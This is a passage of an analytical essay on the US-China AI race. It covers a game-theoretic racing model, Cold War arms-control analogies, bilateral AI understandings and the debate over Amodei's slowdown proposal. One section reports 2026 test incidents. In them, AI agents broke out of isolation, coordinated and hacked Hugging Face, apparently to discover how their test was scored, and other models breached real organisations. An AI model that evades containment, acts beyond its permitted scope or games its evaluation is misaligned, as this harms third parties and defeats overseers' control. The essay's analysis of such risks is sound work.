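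Suppose that politicians and advisers convince both laboratories that losing would be much worse than they had thought, which raises enmity to 0.8. The technology and the real danger have not changed. The loss from the cut is still 0.005, but the gain is now 0.008, so both laboratories make the cut. They keep cutting until safety has fallen to 0.625, where the gain and the loss are equal again, and the chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 37.5 per cent.

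Both laboratories are worse off by their own standards. Each can expect a payoff of 0.375, compared with 0.6 if both had kept complete safety at the same level of enmity. Neither can recover the higher payoff alone, because the one that slowed down would lose more often. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest agreements between teams and recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

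| Enmity | Safety level each laboratory chooses | Risk of disaster | Risk of disaster if both know each other's capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 67% |

The last column shows, surprisingly, that the race is more dangerous when both laboratories know who is ahead. The leader can then reduce its precautions just enough to discourage the other from overtaking, so its safety level equals its lead in capability divided by enmity. If the American laboratory leads by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4. The Chinese laboratory would have to go down to 0.2 to overtake it, which would give it a payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff if the Americans win, so it has no reason to overtake. At an enmity of 0.8, the same lead produces a safety level of only 0.25.

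The model therefore partly supports both sides. It shows how frightening talk could make a race more dangerous, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared. It also shows that when capabilities are public, a leader with a long lead is safer than one with a short lead, as Aschenbrenner and Anthropic say.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues' model takes enmity as an input, so it shows what would happen if talk of a race increased enmity, but not whether it does. Zhang and Dafoe's survey offers little help, because the nationalist article it included hardly changed respondents' views, and the public doesn't decide how long a laboratory tests its models. A study of executives and engineers would be much more useful.

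The model also has one race, one winner and no second chances, whereas real laboratories release AI systems every few months and can learn from small failures. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, but a real company may lose customers if its system leaks their files. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review by a political scientist at Uppsala University, describes another model, by Stafford and colleagues, in which spending on safety increases the risk because developers feel confident enough to release less mature systems sooner.

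The model assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other team, which may hide the most important point about the American side. At an enmity of 0.5, two laboratories choose complete safety but five choose a safety level of 0.4, even though nothing about China has changed. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so they could be cutting corners mostly because of each other, in which case better relations with Beijing would do little to stop it.

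The model also does not cover war, the other half of the 2018 warning. It includes no governments, armies or treaties.

### Agreements between enemies

The best reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and regularly said so. Their fear of each other led them to negotiate. In 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and on limits to their own missiles in 1972.

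In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson accepts more of the security framing than most people who want cooperation do. He thinks AI could become a weapon of mass destruction and calls the rivalry a new Cold War. He believes China's leaders have good reason to feel insecure, since an American company built Mythos first and the White House openly seeks AI dominance. He thinks they might respond by moving against Taiwan, perhaps without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and daring Washington to resist. He proposes a rapid move to détente, based on AI arms control.

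Security officials may also find some deals easier to reach than trade officials do. In a trade negotiation, each side compares its gains with the other's. Two generals who want to avoid an accidental war need only agree on how to prevent one, which they can do without liking or trusting each other. Leaders known for toughness also have some protection from the sort of attack that Sanders faced.

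But Cold War arms control failed from 1945 to 1949, when only America had the atomic bomb, and Ferguson compares the present with those years. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same researchers think the 1968 treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If Ferguson's comparison is right, serious AI arms control should come after China has caught up or after a scare like the Cuban missile crisis, and no American president would choose either route.

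Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology built by private companies, that software is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows which policies won't work for AI. Kreps and colleagues conclude that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and suggest new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

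Verification is probably the hardest part of cooperating on AI risk. Satellites can photograph large data centres as well as missile silos, which is why several of the proposals that Hatz reviews treat chips as the equivalent of nuclear material. But satellite images can't show whether a person or a program approved an air strike.

Cooperation on safety is a more modest alternative. Jeffrey Ding studied when America shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China and when it held back. According to Hatz, he found that more complex technology required more trust, because explaining it could expose secrets. Governments might want to share permissive action links, for example, which are locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. It is easy to tell a rival that such locks are a good idea, but explaining exactly how a laboratory contains a powerful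 AI model could reveal a good deal about the model.

Others expect cooperation and rivalry to continue together. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) predicts that engineers and companies will cooperate on technical standards and safety while governments compete secretly over military systems. He relies on research showing that trade and energy links between the European Union and Russia survived years of worsening political relations. This precedent weakens his case, because Europe gave up most of its Russian gas after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The American and Chinese governments have also done nearly the opposite of what he predicts, since their clearest understandings about AI concern the armed forces.

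### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and no joint statement followed. Two months later Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. But when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima that November, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

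The Biden administration was tightening its chip controls throughout this period, so a strong security framing did not prevent the Lima understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. But the understanding required little of either side. No evidence suggests that either leader wanted to let a computer launch nuclear missiles, and neither had to let the other verify compliance.

Xi spent three days in Washington in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts valued the working groups because they could help stop disputes from escalating.

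Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in one version as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another as covering only major military operations. The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own target, while the second would allow thousands of them as long as a general had ordered the attack.

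The Chinese account is vaguer. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, Xi called for coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The ministry also said that Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's preferred name for AI, but it described no specific mechanism. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Some observers thought the meeting was a distraction, including the foreign-policy scholar Hal Brands. In the American Enterprise Institute commentary *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict's Future* (2026), he called the meeting "ridiculous" and argued that great-power competition had become unrelenting.

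Bessent's interview is good evidence against the claim that a security framing rules out cooperation. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and he praised the new limits on rented chips that the Commerce Department had announced three days before the leaders met. He saw no contradiction between these positions and the promise about human involvement, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". Earlier in the year he had written that the real threat to AI safety was any country other than America setting the global standard, yet in November he announced an agreement with China.

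Bessent's part in the talks also complicates the idea that security officials make better negotiators. He runs the Treasury, yet he reported progress on military AI in the same interview in which he had nothing specific to announce on trade. The subject seems to have mattered more than his department. Both governments want to avoid a war started by machine error, but on trade each wants a larger share of the other's market.

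Still, none of the understandings so far limits the competition over AI capability. Neither government has agreed to limit the size of a training run, test a model before its release or let foreign inspectors into a data centre. The security framing is one explanation, since an official who believes that a few months' lead could be decisive won't trade it for a promise she can't verify. But Trump also opposes most regulation of AI companies at home, and those companies could lose money under strict limits. He might well have rejected global rules even if China had no AI industry.

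### When the laboratories' own agents became the danger

The most alarming AI incidents of 2026 came from American companies' own tests, not from a Chinese attack. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

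In the Copenhagen School's terms, incidents like these could change what people see as the threat. In Aschenbrenner's essay, the threat is the Chinese Communist Party. If the threat is instead AI that its own makers can't control, all of humanity is in danger and the Chinese government is a possible partner. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the hacks made safety worries real to people who had dismissed them, and that it hardly matters for this purpose whether uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence was the cause.

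The cause matters a great deal for policy, however. If the tests were careless, each company can fix its own procedures without consulting Beijing. If no company yet knows how to contain such agents, a Chinese laboratory could make the same mistake, and America can't protect itself by improving its own laboratories.

The incidents seem to have added a second threat without removing the first. Chinese and American leaders now both talk about keeping AI under human control, and they chose incidents as the subject of their new channel. But Ferguson quotes a 2026 conversation in which Bessent told a journalist that it would be "game over" if America didn't win at AI, and also warned that somebody could use AI to create something ten times worse than Covid. The two fears lead to different policies only when slowing down at home would let the rival catch up.

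The incident channel may be most useful to people who take the rivalry seriously. If AI agents in an American test broke into a Chinese hospital network, officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from American computers and might retaliate. A call to say that a private company had lost control of a test could prevent that, if Beijing believed it. To be believed, American officials would probably have to share records of what the agents did, which might reveal how the company's best model works. They would also have to admit an embarrassing failure to their main rival. The channel will be of little use if each government waits for the other to go first.

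### The argument over "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked his industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that preventing harm now required "pacing the rate of capabilities advancement" so that work on the risks could keep up, though progress would still seem fast. He listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks, and said commercial pressure could make them worse.

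Alberto summarises the plan in three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Then laboratories in America and other democracies would coordinate. Eventually there would be some international coordination that included China. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well.

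*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and rented computing power. He combined a warning about AI with the usual warning about China. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China chose not to slow down.

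Chinese state newspapers paid more attention to the second warning than the first. Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* reports that the state-backed *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back and said that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that *China Daily* compared the plan to a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list. The same *China Daily* article supported the planned safety talks with Washington, and China's standards agency has warned that AI may go beyond human control. Part of the disagreement is therefore about who sets the terms.

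The Baruch Plan met a similar objection. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from this that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Amodei would deny China chips first and invite it to coordinate later, so it's not surprising that Beijing read his plan this way.

American critics attacked it from the other direction. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who had dismissed the calls to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The worry that a slowdown would help China has some basis. If American progress ran at half speed while Chinese laboratories kept their pace, a six-month lead would disappear in a year. But if Chinese firms rely on American models as much as Anthropic says, a slower leader would also slow its followers, and the lead would last longer than a year, though nobody knows how much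 longer.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds it contradictory to say that AI may soon be too powerful for people to control and also assume that America would control it after winning. He also thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's fear of a race to the bottom but asks why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed pace would tend to protect whoever is in front when it starts, which gives Beijing another reason for suspicion even if Amodei is sincere.

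The racing model helps to show where Amodei and his Chinese critics disagree. With public information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Chip controls might double a lead of 0.2 to 0.4, which at an enmity of 0.5 would raise the safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. If the controls also doubled enmity to 1, safety would stay at 0.4. Amodei's argument needs the controls to lengthen the lead by a larger factor than they raise enmity.

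The American lead has not grown since the controls began. As for hostility, Beijing's newspapers were scathing, but Xi still went to Washington less than two weeks after the essay appeared, and he met Trump in Shenzhen despite the new chip rule in November. Governments can evidently keep talking under a good deal of pressure. In the model, though, the laboratories choose how careful to be, and there is little public evidence on whether Chinese or American laboratories now test their AI models less because of each other.
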